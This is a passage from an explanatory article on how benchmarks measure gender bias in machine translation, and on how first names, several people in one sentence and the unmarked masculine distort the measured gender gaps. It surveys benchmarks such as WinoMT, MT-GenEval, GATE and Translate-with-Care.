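# How names, several people in one sentence, and the unmarked masculine distort measurements of gender bias in machine translation

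## How gender gaps in translation are measured, and what can distort them

Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic difference in how translation software handles women and men. Systems tend to pick masculine or stereotyped forms when the original text leaves a person's gender open, and to make more mistakes about women than about men when the text makes gender clear. The Finnish pronoun *hän* means both "he" and "she", but in February 2025 DeepL and Google Translate both turned a pair of Finnish sentences, the first calling *hän* a doctor and the second a nurse, into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." The example comes from *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, a review of 133 papers by Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025). They found broad agreement in that literature that systems, including the large language models that now do much of the translating, still reinforce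 stereotypes and default to the masculine.

To measure the bias, researchers build a benchmark, a fixed set of test sentences, some about women and some about men, with a fixed procedure for scoring the translations. They usually use it to calculate the gender gap, the system's score on the masculine sentences minus its score on the feminine ones. A positive gap means the system does better on sentences about men.

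A measured gender gap depends on the test sentences as well as on the translation system. Three ordinary features of a sentence can change it: a first name that hints at gender, the presence of more than one person, and a masculine form used for people in general. Benchmark designers disagree about how to handle such sentences, and understanding why requires some knowledge of how languages mark gender and how the scoring works.

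### How languages mark gender

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for labelling gender in translated text, sorts languages into three types, following a European Parliament report.

In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish, French, Italian and German, gender can show on nouns, articles, adjectives or participles, which have to agree with one another. In Spanish, a female doctor is *la doctora* and a male doctor is *el doctor*. In French, *l'infirmière* and *l'infirmier* (a female and a male nurse) have the same article, and only the noun's ending differs. The Italian noun *insegnante* ("teacher") has one form for everybody, so in "old teacher" the adjective shows the gender: *vecchia insegnante* or *vecchio insegnante*. In German, a female dancer is a *Tänzerin* and a male dancer is a *Tänzer*. The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't show the speaker's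 gender, but a translator has to choose between the Italian *contenta* for a woman and *contento* for a man.

English belongs to the second type, natural gender languages. Most of its nouns for people can refer to someone of any gender, and gender appears mainly in pronouns such as "he" and "her" and in a limited number of nouns such as "mother" and "actress".

Basque is an example of the third type, genderless languages. About three-quarters of a million people speak it, most of them in the Basque Country of Spain and France. It has no grammatical gender, and even its personal pronouns are neutral. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) explain in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* that Basque speakers convey gender through words such as *mutil* ("boy") and *izeba* ("aunt"), and that a few occupations have separate words for women and men. First names can also indicate gender,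 as Aitor is typically a man's name and Ane a woman's.

A translator working from English into Spanish often has to add a gender that is not in the English, while one working from Spanish into Basque mostly drops it. Researchers use a different type of measurement for each case.

### Gender accuracy

When the source states a person's gender and the target language marks it, researchers can check whether the translation gets it right. Gender accuracy is the share of such people whose gender is translated correctly.

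*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the first challenge set for this bias. The paper includes the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a correct Spanish translation uses *la doctora*, not *el doctor*. The sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender, so both *la enfermera* and *el enfermero* are acceptable, and the nurse is not counted in the accuracy score.

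In the example, the doctor and the nurse are referents, meaning people or groups that a sentence mentions (benchmark papers also call them "entities"). "Her" is a gender cue, meaning anything in the source that indicates a referent's gender. Pronouns and words like "mother" are cues, but whether first names are cues is disputed. The nurse is an ambiguous referent, meaning one whose gender the source does not establish.

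Checking thousands of translations by hand is slow, so researchers automate it. *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), an Amazon benchmark for translation out of English into eight languages, provides two human translations of each test sentence, one with the right gender and one with the wrong gender, identical in every other respect. A program lists the words that occur only in the wrong-gender translation, and if the system's output contains any of them, the sentence counts as incorrect. One item concerns a male librarian who is run over by a car, so the list for the Spanish includes *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*, the feminine forms of "librarian" and "run over". The method can miss an error if the system uses a synonym that isn't on the list and gives it the wrong gender. Even so, it agreed reasonably well with professional translators, with F-scores (a measure of agreement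 that runs from 0 to 1) between 0.80 and 0.89 depending on the language.

An accuracy figure is of little use for measuring bias until it is split by gender. On a test with equal numbers of men and women, a system that always writes the masculine gets every man right and every woman wrong, so its accuracy is 50% and its gender gap is 100 percentage points. This is an extreme version of the masculine default, the tendency to produce masculine forms when a gender cue is missing or ignored.

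### The quality gap

Gender accuracy is of little use for translation into Basque, because a Basque sentence seldom has a gendered form to check. Researchers instead test whether the whole translation gets worse when the person in the source is a woman. They use contrastive pairs, which are two versions of one sentence that differ only in the gender of a referent, such as "Her family moved to the midwest" and "His family moved to the midwest". Some papers call these counterfactual versions. The system translates both, a program scores each translation against a human reference translation, and the quality gap is the difference in overall score between the masculine and the feminine versions.

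*Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to translation into English. One pair has the Spanish sentences *Tengo amigos que son amos de casa*, with masculine forms, and *Tengo amigas que son amas de casa*, with feminine ones. Both have the same English reference, "I have friends who are homemakers", so a difference in score can only come from a difference in the system's output. Across 26 languages, Meta's NLLB-200 system scored 3.8 points higher on average when translating from the masculine version, as measured by spBLEU, a variant of BLEU that works on fragments of words.

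BLEU is one of three scores that come up again and again in this literature:

- BLEU, as Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe it, combines the shares of the output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in a reference translation, with a penalty for outputs that are too short.
- chrF++, which Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, proposed, counts the overlap between output and reference in sequences of up to six characters and in single words and word pairs, and gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra material.
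- TER, or translation edit rate, from Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and shifts that would turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference, so that lower is better.

BLEU, chrF++ and TER don't measure meaning. In an example from Snover and colleagues, an output means the same as its 13-word reference except for one missing word, but it needs four edits, for a TER of 31%. The scores also treat gender errors differently. If the reference has *doctora* and the output has *doctor*, BLEU counts a miss for that word and for every longer sequence that contains it, while chrF++ gives partial credit for the letters the two words share. A two-point gap on one scale is therefore not comparable with a two-point gap on another.

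What a quality gap measures also depends on the target language. If that language marks gender, wrong gender endings lower the score along with other errors. Currey and colleagues translated English contrastive pairs with three commercial systems in 2022 and found that BLEU was 9.6 points higher on the masculine versions, averaged over eight target languages. Some of that gap must come from gender errors. But a German speaker reviewed the English–German pairs with the most extreme gaps and found that most also differed in quality in parts of the sentence unrelated to gender. In one example, from a model the team had trained itself, "I wanted my father back" became the German for "I wanted my father", which is close, while "I wanted my mother back" became the German for "I took care of my mother". Both translations have the correct gender, but the one about the mother is less accurate.

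A third set-up uses the same scores to measure which gender a system tends to produce when the source leaves gender open. Costa-jussà and colleagues also translated English sentences of this kind and compared each output with a masculine and then a feminine reference. The average score was more than 8 spBLEU points lower with the feminine references. This difference cannot show that women get worse translations, because both scores come from the same output.

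### How a test sentence can move the gap

A confound is a feature of the test items that changes the measured gap and that readers can mistake for the bias under study. Three invented sentences show how this happens. The first two assume an English–Spanish system that follows fixed rules. It ignores "himself" and "herself" and gives an engineer the gender of whatever name or family word is in the sentence. If there is neither, it uses the masculine.

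Names in test sentences can hide a system's failure to follow pronouns. Given "Maria, our engineer, introduced herself," a system translating into Spanish may use the name to choose the correct *nuestra ingeniera*. If it also gets "Mario, our engineer, introduced himself" right, the gender gap on this pair is zero. Without the names, the same system may translate "Our engineer introduced herself" with the masculine *nuestro ingeniero*, while still getting the masculine version right. On a test made up of sentences like these, the gap is 100 points. Names can also distort a quality gap, because making a contrastive pair from a sentence with a name requires swapping the name, and the system may misspell one of the two.

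If a system takes the engineer's gender from "brother", the only family word in *The engineer introduced herself to my brother*, it writes *el ingeniero* whether the English has "herself" or "himself". It gets the male engineers right and the female engineers wrong, a gap of 100 points in favour of men. With "sister" instead of "brother", it writes *la ingeniera* both times, and the gap is just as large in favour of women. A benchmark with more brothers than sisters would therefore show a preference for men, even though much of the gap came from the system's failure to distinguish the two people in the sentence.

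The third case concerns the quality gap in a system that translates from Spanish into English. *Los vecinos protestaron* means "The neighbours protested". *Vecinos* is masculine in form but can refer to a group of men and women. This is the unmarked masculine, a grammatically masculine form used for a mixed group, for people in general or for someone of unknown gender, though linguists argue over how neutral it really is. The feminine version, *Las vecinas protestaron*, refers only to women. Suppose the system correctly translates it as "The female neighbours protested", but the reference for both versions is "The neighbours protested". The output then needs one deletion to match the reference. TER counts the full stop as a word, so the reference has four words and the score is 25%, against 0% for the masculine version. The system has lost points on the feminine sentence for keeping its meaning.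 A separate reference with "female" in it would instead penalise a system that wrote plain "neighbours". With *Mi vecino protestó* and *Mi vecina protestó*, about one neighbour, the same system might write "My neighbour protested" both times, and the gap would vanish.

In the sentences about engineers, the two versions of each pair differ only in gender, and the distortion comes from something else in the sentence. In the last example, the versions differ in more than gender, because *los vecinos* can refer to a mixed group as well as to men, while *las vecinas* refers only to women.

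Test designers have handled sentences that could distort the measured gender gap in three ways. Some leave them out. For their contrastive pairs, Currey and colleagues excluded sentences with first names "to avoid confounds", and also excluded sentences that mentioned people of different genders. Others keep the sentences and label them, as Murillo and colleagues did in their benchmark FLORES+Gender, so they can compare the gap with and without a given feature. A third group treats the way a system translates ambiguous cases as the bias to measure. Rescigno and colleagues counted how often ambiguous English referents became masculine or feminine in Italian, and found that one model, TowerLLM, made 215 masculine and 35 feminine.

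## Three approaches: leave the sentences out, label them, or test the response to them

The three approaches reflect different ideas of what a gender gap should measure. A designer who wants to know whether a system can link "herself" to "engineer" needs sentences with no other clues to the engineer's gender. Measuring how the system will treat women in ordinary text requires sentences with names, several people and generic masculines, because ordinary text contains them.

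### Leaving the sentences out

*Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2021) makes the most direct case for leaving ambiguous sentences out. If an English sentence doesn't give a janitor's gender, neither a masculine nor a feminine translation is a mistake. Renduchintala and Williams therefore built their test from sentences with only one correct gender, where they call gender errors "not forgivable".

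They wrote a small grammar of English, with 82 commands, that generates sentences combining an occupation with a "trigger", a pronoun or family word that fixes the person's gender. "My nurse is a good father" is one of their examples, and "That janitor arrives early for her shift" is another. Pronouns need care because they can refer to somebody outside the sentence. In "Carlotta's dog accompanies her to kindergarden", "her" could be Carlotta or some other girl. To rule out such second readings, Renduchintala and Williams relied on Binding Theory, the part of Chomsky's syntax that deals with which nouns a pronoun can or must refer to. (The janitor sentence is arguably a lapse, since a janitor could arrive early for another woman's shift.)

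They then translated the sentences into 20 languages. With M2M-100, an open multilingual model, accuracy ranged from 73% in German to 44% in Urdu. It was higher for men than for women in every language, and for women it was around 40% in most of them.

Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues used even plainer sentences in *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Their test set, SimpleGEN, consists of 1,332 sentences of at most 12 words, made from templates, each with one occupation and one clear gender cue, such as "My sister is a physician" or "That physician is a funny lady!" Four commercial English–Spanish systems all translated the physician in the second sentence as *médico*, the masculine form. The researchers scored translations with a dictionary of occupations that lists synonyms, so *doctora* and *médica* both pass for a female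 physician. An output with no recognisable form of the occupation counts as inconclusive.

Plain sentences make it easy to see what a change to the system does. The team combined several techniques that make a translation model run faster and measured the effect on its translations. For English–German, BLEU on an ordinary test set fell by only 9%, from 27.2 to 24.7, while accuracy for women in stereotypically male jobs fell by 53%, from 31.6% to 14.8%.

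Even in a test this clean, the measured gender gap depends on the mix of jobs. In SimpleGEN, the unmodified English–Spanish model gets the gender right for 88.2% of men in stereotypically male jobs and 41.7% of women in those jobs, a gap of 46.5 points in favour of men. In stereotypically female jobs, it is right for 69.4% of women and 48.1% of men, a gap of 21.3 points in favour of women. Because SimpleGEN has 814 sentences with male jobs and only 518 with female ones, the overall gap is about 20 points in favour of men. Weighting the two sets equally would reduce it to under 13 points without any change to the model or its outputs.

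MT-GenEval applies the "leave them out" approach to real text. Currey and colleagues took its English sentences from Wikipedia and divided the benchmark into two test sets with different rules.

The counterfactual set has 600 segments, which form 300 contrastive pairs. Reviewers accepted a segment only if it mentioned at least one person of stated gender, nobody of a different gender, and no first names. These exclusions guard against confounds and also make the segments easier to rewrite. Annotators had to turn every segment about women into one about men, or the reverse, by swapping all the gendered words, which is simple only when everyone mentioned has the same gender and there are no first names. Professional translators translated the original and then edited that translation to fit the swapped version, so that the two references would stay close in wording.

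The contextual set has 1,100 sentences, half about women and half about men. Each mentions only one person, by profession, and contains no gendered words. The person's gender appears only in the two preceding sentences, which the system also receives. The team filtered out sentences containing common first names, using lists from US and UK census data. For each gender, 150 sentences have a stereotypically female profession, 150 a stereotypically male one and 250 a neutral one, so a system that guesses from stereotypes alone should get about half the sentences right.

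Both sets use the word-list check, under which an output fails if it contains any word that is in the wrong-gender reference but not in the correct one. In the counterfactual set, a pair counts as correct only if both outputs pass. A system that always writes the masculine therefore scores zero on that set, instead of the 50% it would get if each sentence counted separately. A system that picks a gender at random for each sentence scores about 25%.

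The rule only checks for wrong words, so it passes a translation that avoids gender altogether, as it should, but it also passes one that leaves the person out. Currey and colleagues also could not check the rule against human judgement on the counterfactual set, because their evaluators disagreed too much. The good agreement they reported is for the contextual set only.

The three commercial systems had an average quality gap of 9.6 BLEU points, ranging from less than half a point in Arabic to 15.3 points in Russian. On the contextual set, professional translators judged between 50.5% (Arabic) and 61.3% (Hindi) of these systems' outputs correct, so the systems made little use of the preceding sentences. These figures are from 2022, but newer designs have not solved the problem. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) found that decoder-only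 models, the type behind today's large language models, do not generally beat older translation models on gender-specific measures.

Leaving these sentences out makes MT-GenEval less realistic, and Currey and colleagues list the omission among its limitations. The omission is substantial. In FLORES+Gender, which Murillo and colleagues built from ordinary news, travel and children's texts, about half of the 155 English sentences with gendered references contain a proper name. A system that relies on first names would do worse on MT-GenEval than on its users' text, and one that confuses the people in a sentence would do better.

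Some sentences that should have been left out also remain. One in the contextual set reads "Hasanova was the chief brigadier in 1970 and led four brigades at that factory." It has no first name, but *Hasanova* is the feminine form of the surname *Hasanov*, so a system that ignored the context could still get the gender right from the ending. The contextual set pairs only the references. Pairing the sources too would have reduced this problem, because the gender-swapped version would have had to change the surname.

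Such hints seem to matter. Three models that Currey and colleagues trained without context scored between 62.5% and 66.7% on the contextual set, well above the 50% expected from the balance of professions. They suspect that the models infer gender from source words that correlate with it. Surnames like Hasanova would be one example. The lenient scoring rule, which counts every output without a listed word as correct, could also explain part of the excess.

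The limit of one individual applies only to the main sentence. In the item about the librarian, the context reads "Paul intervenes and overpowers him, but he wriggles free." It contains a first name and two men, and a careless reader might take either man for the librarian. Confusing them does no harm here because both are men, but the published rules would also allow a woman in the context.

The counterfactual pairs also have problems. The woman whose family moved to the Midwest was "permanently scarred by dour nuns", and in the masculine version the nuns become monks because of the rule against people of different genders. But the French references use *religieuses* and *moines*, which are different nouns rather than two forms of one noun, and a system may simply be better at translating one of them. Currey and colleagues also report that an annotator turned "nurse" into "male nurse" when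 making a masculine version, although the instructions prohibited this.

### Labelling them

Labelling means keeping the awkward sentences and recording what is awkward about each. Rarrick, Naik and colleagues (2023) used this approach extensively in *GATE*, a Microsoft test set with roughly 2,000 English sentences for each of its target languages, Spanish, French and Italian. Every sentence includes at least one referent whose gender is unspecified in the English but shown in the translation.

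To build an example, a linguist writes one translation for each possible combination of genders. "I know a Turk who lives in Paris" has two Italian translations, one with *una turca* and one with *un turco*. A sentence about two people whose genders are ambiguous and can vary independently would need four translations, and one about three such people would need eight. The translations can differ only in the words that mark gender.

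The linguist then lists the ambiguous referents, with the masculine and feminine forms each one takes in the translations. "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer" has two occupations but one person, so the entry is "nurse=lawyer" and there are two Spanish translations, not four. In "I heard the thief insult his interlocutor", only the interlocutor goes on the list for Italian, because "his" makes the thief a man and the speaker's gender, though unknown, doesn't change the Italian sentence. In GATE, a first name doesn't determine a person's gender unless it belongs to a well-known public figure.

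Finally, the example gets tags. Some record the grammatical role of the ambiguous referent, such as subject, direct object or indirect object. Others record the type of noun, such as profession, nationality or family relationship. There are also tags for plurals, questions and adjectives. In the Spanish data, 1,638 examples have an ambiguous subject and 181 an ambiguous direct object.

Rarrick and colleagues designed GATE to test gender rewriters, programs that take a translation with one gender and produce the alternative. They argue for tags because a rewriter may do well when the ambiguous noun is the subject and badly when it is the object. An average over all sentences would hide this difference, and with nine subjects for every object, it would be almost as high as the score on subjects. They reported their own results by language and direction, without a breakdown by subject and object.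 In Spanish, their rewriter correctly produced 50% of the masculine alternatives and 40% of the feminine ones.

Labels are most clearly useful in a test set where the results by label contradict the overall impression. In *Test Suites Task*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023) tested 11 systems on 200 segments they had assembled from TED talks for English–German translation. They divided the segments into two categories. In the first, the sentence contains a gender cue. In the second, speakers refer to themselves, as in "I'm a journalist", and only the speaker's recorded gender determines which German form counts as correct.

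GPT-4 got 78% of the gendered words right overall. It was right 83% of the time for women and 80% for men when the sentence contained a gender cue, but 11% for women and 96% for men when it didn't. All 11 systems did slightly better on women than on men when the sentence stated the gender, and much worse on women when it didn't. Without the labels, a reader would see a moderate gap in favour of men and might conclude that the systems misread "she". Only 23 feminine segments lack a cue, so the individual percentages are imprecise, but a pattern shared by all 11 systems is hard to attribute to chance.

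Rescigno and colleagues label individual referents instead of whole sentences. In their ConGA guidelines, each person in the English gets a letter (M, F or A for ambiguous) and a number, and the gendered words in the Italian get matching tags. First names are usually tagged A. Translating an M as feminine or an F as masculine counts as an error, while giving a gender to an A counts towards bias. TowerLLM often used masculine forms for ambiguous referents but made only eight errors, all of them feminine referents translated as masculine. The numbering also reveals inconsistencies that a count of masculine and feminine words would miss. In one sentence, TowerLLM gave the same "you" a feminine adjective, *asciutta* ("dry"), and a few words later a masculine one, *bravo* ("good").

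The quality of labels depends on the annotators, and the unmarked masculine is especially hard to label. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) discusses the legal phrase "A judge must certify that he has familiarized himself with...", where "he" might be a particular man or any judge at all. The project's guidelines ruled out labeling someone as masculine merely because of a noun like "actor", but didn't cover pronouns. GATE has a tag for referents that a generic masculine could describe, but Rarrick and colleagues later found that only the Italian data included it consistently. A single linguist annotated ConGA, so there is no measure of how often a second one would have disagreed.

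### Testing the response directly

The third group of designers objects that excluding these sentences or setting them aside gets the priorities wrong, because people who use translation software constantly encounter names and generic masculines and can't filter them out first. If a system translates an unnamed engineer as a man, or confuses which of two people is the woman, that is the bias its users experience, not noise in the measurement.

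*Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023) applies this argument to names. Most research on gender in translation has used occupations, and translators often put an occupation of unknown gender into the masculine by convention, so a masculine form there is at least defensible. But a named person should keep their gender in every word that refers to them. Names are also far more varied than occupations. The paper concedes that nobody can tell from a name alone whether a translation has the particular person's gender right, and sees this as a reason to build systems that account for the ambiguity.

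Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, test names and pairs of people together. Their 3,950 items are for translation into English from six genderless languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Indonesian. Each item mentions two people of different gender and then uses a neutral pronoun for one of them. In an Indonesian example, Isabella likes sports, Ali likes music, and *dia* wants to become a professional athlete. The expected translation of *dia* is "she". To produce it, the system has to infer that *dia* refers to Isabella and treat her name as evidence that she is a woman, which GATE's rules would not allow.

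GPT-4 scored 89% on items like this, where the context settles who the pronoun refers to, and close to zero on the rest, where it doesn't. The second score may partly reflect the choice of reference translation. After a Finnish sentence about a king and a queen, the reference is "One is helpful and kind". Zahraei and Emami preferred "one" to "they" because "they" can be plural, but few English speakers would use "one" here, so a system can fail to match the reference without favouring either gender. Their pronoun counts are better evidence of bias. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate wrote masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. GPT-4 also generated 3,436 of the English sentences behind the test, which is a concern because it was one of the systems evaluated.

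Savoldi and colleagues built INES, a test for the unmarked masculine, alongside their TED segments. It has 162 German sentences, 141 of them with a masculine form that they treat as generic, and checks whether the English translation has an inclusive term such as "police officer" or a masculine one such as "policeman". The inclusive term is always the desired answer. That is easy to accept when the choice is between "humankind" and "mankind", but less obvious in their sentence about *der Polizist* who helped an old lady across the street, because he could be a particular man, in which case "policeman" would be accurate.

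Every direct test needs a standard for what an unbiased system would do, and designers have chosen different ones. If a system makes "nurse" feminine in nine ambiguous sentences out of ten, it has a strong feminine bias for nurses by Rescigno and colleagues' method, which compares the numbers of masculine and feminine forms. Murillo and colleagues use employment statistics as their standard. Their WinoMTeus set has 1,827 Basque sentences with occupations that Basque leaves neutral, and they compare the Spanish and French translations with official figures for the Basque workforce. If nine nurses in ten were women, the system would match those figures exactly. A designer who wants neutral wording would fail all ten translations, because each one gives the nurse a gender.

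Ordinary accuracy does not solve the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) reports accuracy on WinoMT's ambiguous sentences but explains why the figures cannot be interpreted. The correct label for most of those sentences is "neutral", a gender that the target languages seldom use for people, so a natural Spanish translation is marked wrong. In Russian, scores on the ambiguous sentences rose only because the software that identifies gender tagged masculine forms as neutral, so they were counted as correct.

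Direct tests that compare two translations depend on both being good. GAMBIT+ is a benchmark for programs that estimate the quality of a translation without a reference translation. It gives them a masculine and a feminine translation of the same ambiguous English sentence, and counts a higher score for the masculine one as bias. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) finds many pairs in its Icelandic data with wrong or invented feminine forms. In one pair, the word for a nuclear power plant operator is invented, and the "feminine" version is the same word followed by "(fem.)". A program should give such a translation a lower score, so at least part of any preference for the masculine in Icelandic could come from the test items.

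### Benchmarks since 2025

Most of the newer benchmarks mix the approaches. Besides those above, they include mGeNTE, built from European Parliament debates (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025, *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*), and an English–French set (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025, *FairTranslate*).

| Benchmark | Leaves out | Labels | Tests directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-with-Care, Zahraei and Emami | – | Names, titles and family roles | Names; two people of different gender |
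| mGeNTE, Savoldi and colleagues | Mixed genders in one sentence | Whether the English states gender | Generic masculines |
| FairTranslate, Jourdan and colleagues | A second occupation | Whether the English states gender; job stereotypes | Ambiguous occupations; singular "they" |
| ConGA, Rescigno and colleagues | – | Every person in the sentence | Ambiguous referents |
| FLORES+Gender, Murillo and colleagues | – | Names, several people, unmarked masculine | – |
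| WinoMTeus, Murillo and colleagues | – | – | Ambiguous occupations |

For each of its four target languages, mGeNTE has 750 sentences that state gender and 750 that don't. If the people in a sentence needed different genders, the team edited it until one gender fitted everybody, whereas Currey and colleagues would have dropped it. The team kept generic masculines, because the test measures whether a system avoids them. The Parliament's own Italian translation of "Pensioners are in favour..." begins *I pensionati*, which a system could replace with *Le persone pensionate* ("pensioned people"). Five open models generally identified the sentences that needed neutral wording, but did not reliably produce it. Neutral wording is hard to score because there are many ways to achieve it. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentences, all three produced the same result in only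 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

FairTranslate has 2,418 sentence pairs about 62 occupations, and each French sentence comes in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. For ambiguous items, the English is the same for all three, so a system that gives one translation can match at most one reference. The ambiguity label separates these items, where the score measures which gender the system produces, from the rest, where it measures whether the system is right. The references still contain an unmarked masculine. A dietitian's patients are *ses patients*, masculine plural, even when the dietitian is a woman or the sentence is meant to be inclusive. Because the phrase is identical in all three versions, it should have little effect on the difference between their scores.

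*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) varies the number of people in short English texts. Each text is about either one person or two, and mentions an occupation twice, both times with a pronoun. In a one-person example, an architect thinks that her day is going well and is then glad to talk about her career. Human evaluators check whether the Arabic, Russian or Romanian translation still has the right number of people. Models with high scores for general translation quality did not necessarily do well on this test.

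## Whether a first name counts as evidence of gender

A system translating "Gloria is the developer of the company" into German has to choose between the feminine *die Entwicklerin* and the masculine *der Entwickler*. One research model produced the feminine form when the sentence began with "She" and the masculine form when it began with "Gloria". Most people would call the masculine translation a mistake, but several benchmarks would not count it as one, because under their rules the English sentence leaves Gloria's gender open.

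### The case for using names

Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022), who give the Gloria example in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, argue that a system should infer gender from a name when the sentence has no better clue. They accept that such guesses will never be perfect unless the system can look up the person. But a system that ignores the name must still choose a German form, and it usually chooses the masculine, so most of the people it misgenders are women.

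The test uses 28 different English sentences adapted from Wikipedia (the published list has 30, but two appear twice). Each has a gap for a name, such as "[PERSON] was a masterful poet". A program checks whether one noun in the German or French translation matches the name's gender. It ignores articles and adjectives, which, judging by a look at the outputs, were mostly right when the noun was.

The gap is measured using 200 first names and 200 full names, half of them women's and half men's. The first names come from US birth records. A name qualified only if it was more than three times as common for one gender as for the other and the difference was more than 100 births. The full names come from web text, and the team assigned each a gender by looking up the first name in the same records.

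Stereotypes about jobs could distort such a test. If a system always makes "teacher" feminine in German, you can't tell from its translation of "Gloria trained as a school teacher" how it handles "Gloria". The team therefore first ran every sentence with "he" and "she" in place of the name, and dropped it for any system that gave the noun the same gender both times. Each system was thus tested on its own set of sentences, so small differences between systems don't mean much.

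The test included three commercial systems, Google Translate, Bing Translator and Amazon's, and their results were anonymized. In German, they chose the right gender for 98% to 99% of men's first names. For women's first names, two of them were right 84% of the time and the third 58%. The French results were more even, at 96% to 98% for men and 80% to 89% for women. The weakest model, which the team had trained on a small set of TED talks, got all of the men's first names right in German and none of the women's. It could produce the feminine nouns, since its test kept only sentences where "he" and "she" had made a difference to its translation.

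A system that writes the feminine for 84% of women's names and for at most 2% of men's must be responding to the name. The near-perfect scores for men alone don't show this, because a system that always writes the masculine would score 100%.

The figures for full names are less trustworthy. The published list of women includes the racing driver Niki Lauda, the film director Akira Kurosawa, the writer Jean Cocteau and the British politician Robin Cook. At least nine of the 100 people on the list are men, apparently because their first names are more common for girls in the United States. A system that got everyone's gender right would have scored at most 91%, so the best German result for women's full names, 86%, is closer to perfect than it looks. The list of first names doesn't have this problem, because a first name alone, such as "Gloria", doesn't refer to a particular person.

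All these systems date from 2022 or earlier. More recently, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested 470 first names on four open language models with between about 4 and 8 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a person with a given name was male or female, and measured the probability of the answer "female". This probability rose with the share of women among Americans with the name. Adding an occupation, as in "[NAME] is a nurse", shifted the answers towards the gender that dominates the job. In three of the four models, the shift was fairly small for strongly gendered names and larger for ambiguous ones.

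An and colleagues did not test translation, but if translation systems behave the same way, they should mostly use feminine forms for "Gloria" whatever her job, and could use masculine forms for "Taylor" because the sentence says Taylor is an engineer.

The Translate-with-Care benchmark tests names in translation. Zahraei and Emami found that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 89% of the items with a definite answer, compared with 55% for Google Translate and 22% to 27% for the three open systems from Meta's NLLB and Seamless families. However, a wrong pronoun doesn't show whether a system misread the name or picked the wrong person, and many items use titles or family roles instead of names.

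### The case against

Saunders and Olsen take the opposite view in *Gender, names and other mysteries*. They compare assuming that a name always goes with one gender to assuming that a mechanic is a man because most mechanics are. Andrea is a man's name in some countries and a woman's in others, and James can be a surname. The gender associated with a name can also change over the decades, and a translation system rarely has the date of the text. Some people, especially non-binary people, choose a name because it doesn't signal a gender, or keep a name that signals the wrong gender.

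Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn would presumably reject that comparison, since they removed job stereotypes from their test as a distortion but kept the associations of names as knowledge. Parents often choose a name partly to show a child's gender, while people don't choose jobs for that purpose. But names and jobs are not so different as predictors of gender. A name that is just over three times as common for girls as for boys will be wrong for almost a quarter of the people who have it. In the collection of biographies that An and colleagues used, 91% of the nurses are women. "Nurse" would therefore predict gender better there than some names that pass the three-to-one filter, yet it would obviously be absurd for a benchmark to count a male nurse as an error.

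Saunders and Olsen also examined the text that systems learn from. They searched two large collections of English sentences with French, German and Spanish translations, one of film and television subtitles and the other of European Parliament debates. They looked for capitalised words that appear unchanged in both languages, then for grammatically masculine or feminine words close to them in the structure of the translated sentence.

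Where they found both, between 82% and 94% of the sentence pairs, depending on the collection and the language, had no English pronoun such as "he" or "she" to explain the gender. A model trained on such text has to get the gender from something else, and the name is an obvious candidate.

A first name is often poor evidence of gender. Annotators read 100 random translation pairs without pronouns for each language and collection, and judged that the name and the gendered words plausibly referred to the same person in only 20% to 32% of them. One subtitle reads "You're asking me to kill my son, Ruth." The speaker is probably talking to Ruth, but in the German version that a model learns from, her name appears next to the masculine *Sohn*.

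These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. The search for capitalised words also picks up countries and organisations, and a sentence about Portugal lowers the percentages because it has no person's name to match its gendered words. In the Parliament debates, only 22% to 41% of the sentences found had a person's name, although the share seemed to rise once the team also required gendered words in the translation. More importantly, the study doesn't measure how often a name disagrees with the gendered words for the same person, which one would need to know to call names themselves unreliable. It does show that systems learn about names from very messy examples.

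The same caution applies to "John". In the English–French subtitles, "John" appears with masculine words 2.2 times as often as with feminine ones, so nearly a third of these gendered words are feminine. Presumably most of the feminine words describe other people or things. A model may still learn to write masculine forms whenever "John" is in the sentence, even for a woman John is talking to.

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, extend the objection to all language research that infers gender or race from names. They criticise Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn for the idea that some names have an "obvious gender". In one comparison they cite, overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% across tools that make such inferences, and error rates for some groups of people reached 100%. They argue that researchers can't know the error rate in a new setting without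 asking people their gender, which would make the names unnecessary.

Researchers can assign a name with no clear gender to the more likely one or leave the name out, and both options are poor. If a tool rates the Chinese name Miaoran as 60% female and a researcher counts every Miaoran as a woman, all the errors fall on the other 40%. Leaving such names out, as the three-to-one filter does, changes who is in the sample.

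Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to show that a model associates "Marius" with "he". They consider it only "marginally acceptable" to use invented people whom the researcher assumes to be women, and unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people from their names alone. They also separate describing a model's associations from prescribing them. By that standard, reporting that a system treats 84% of women's names as feminine is a description, but calling the other 16% errors is a prescription, because it implies that developers should make the system treat Gloria as a woman.

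### What the labelling rules do with names

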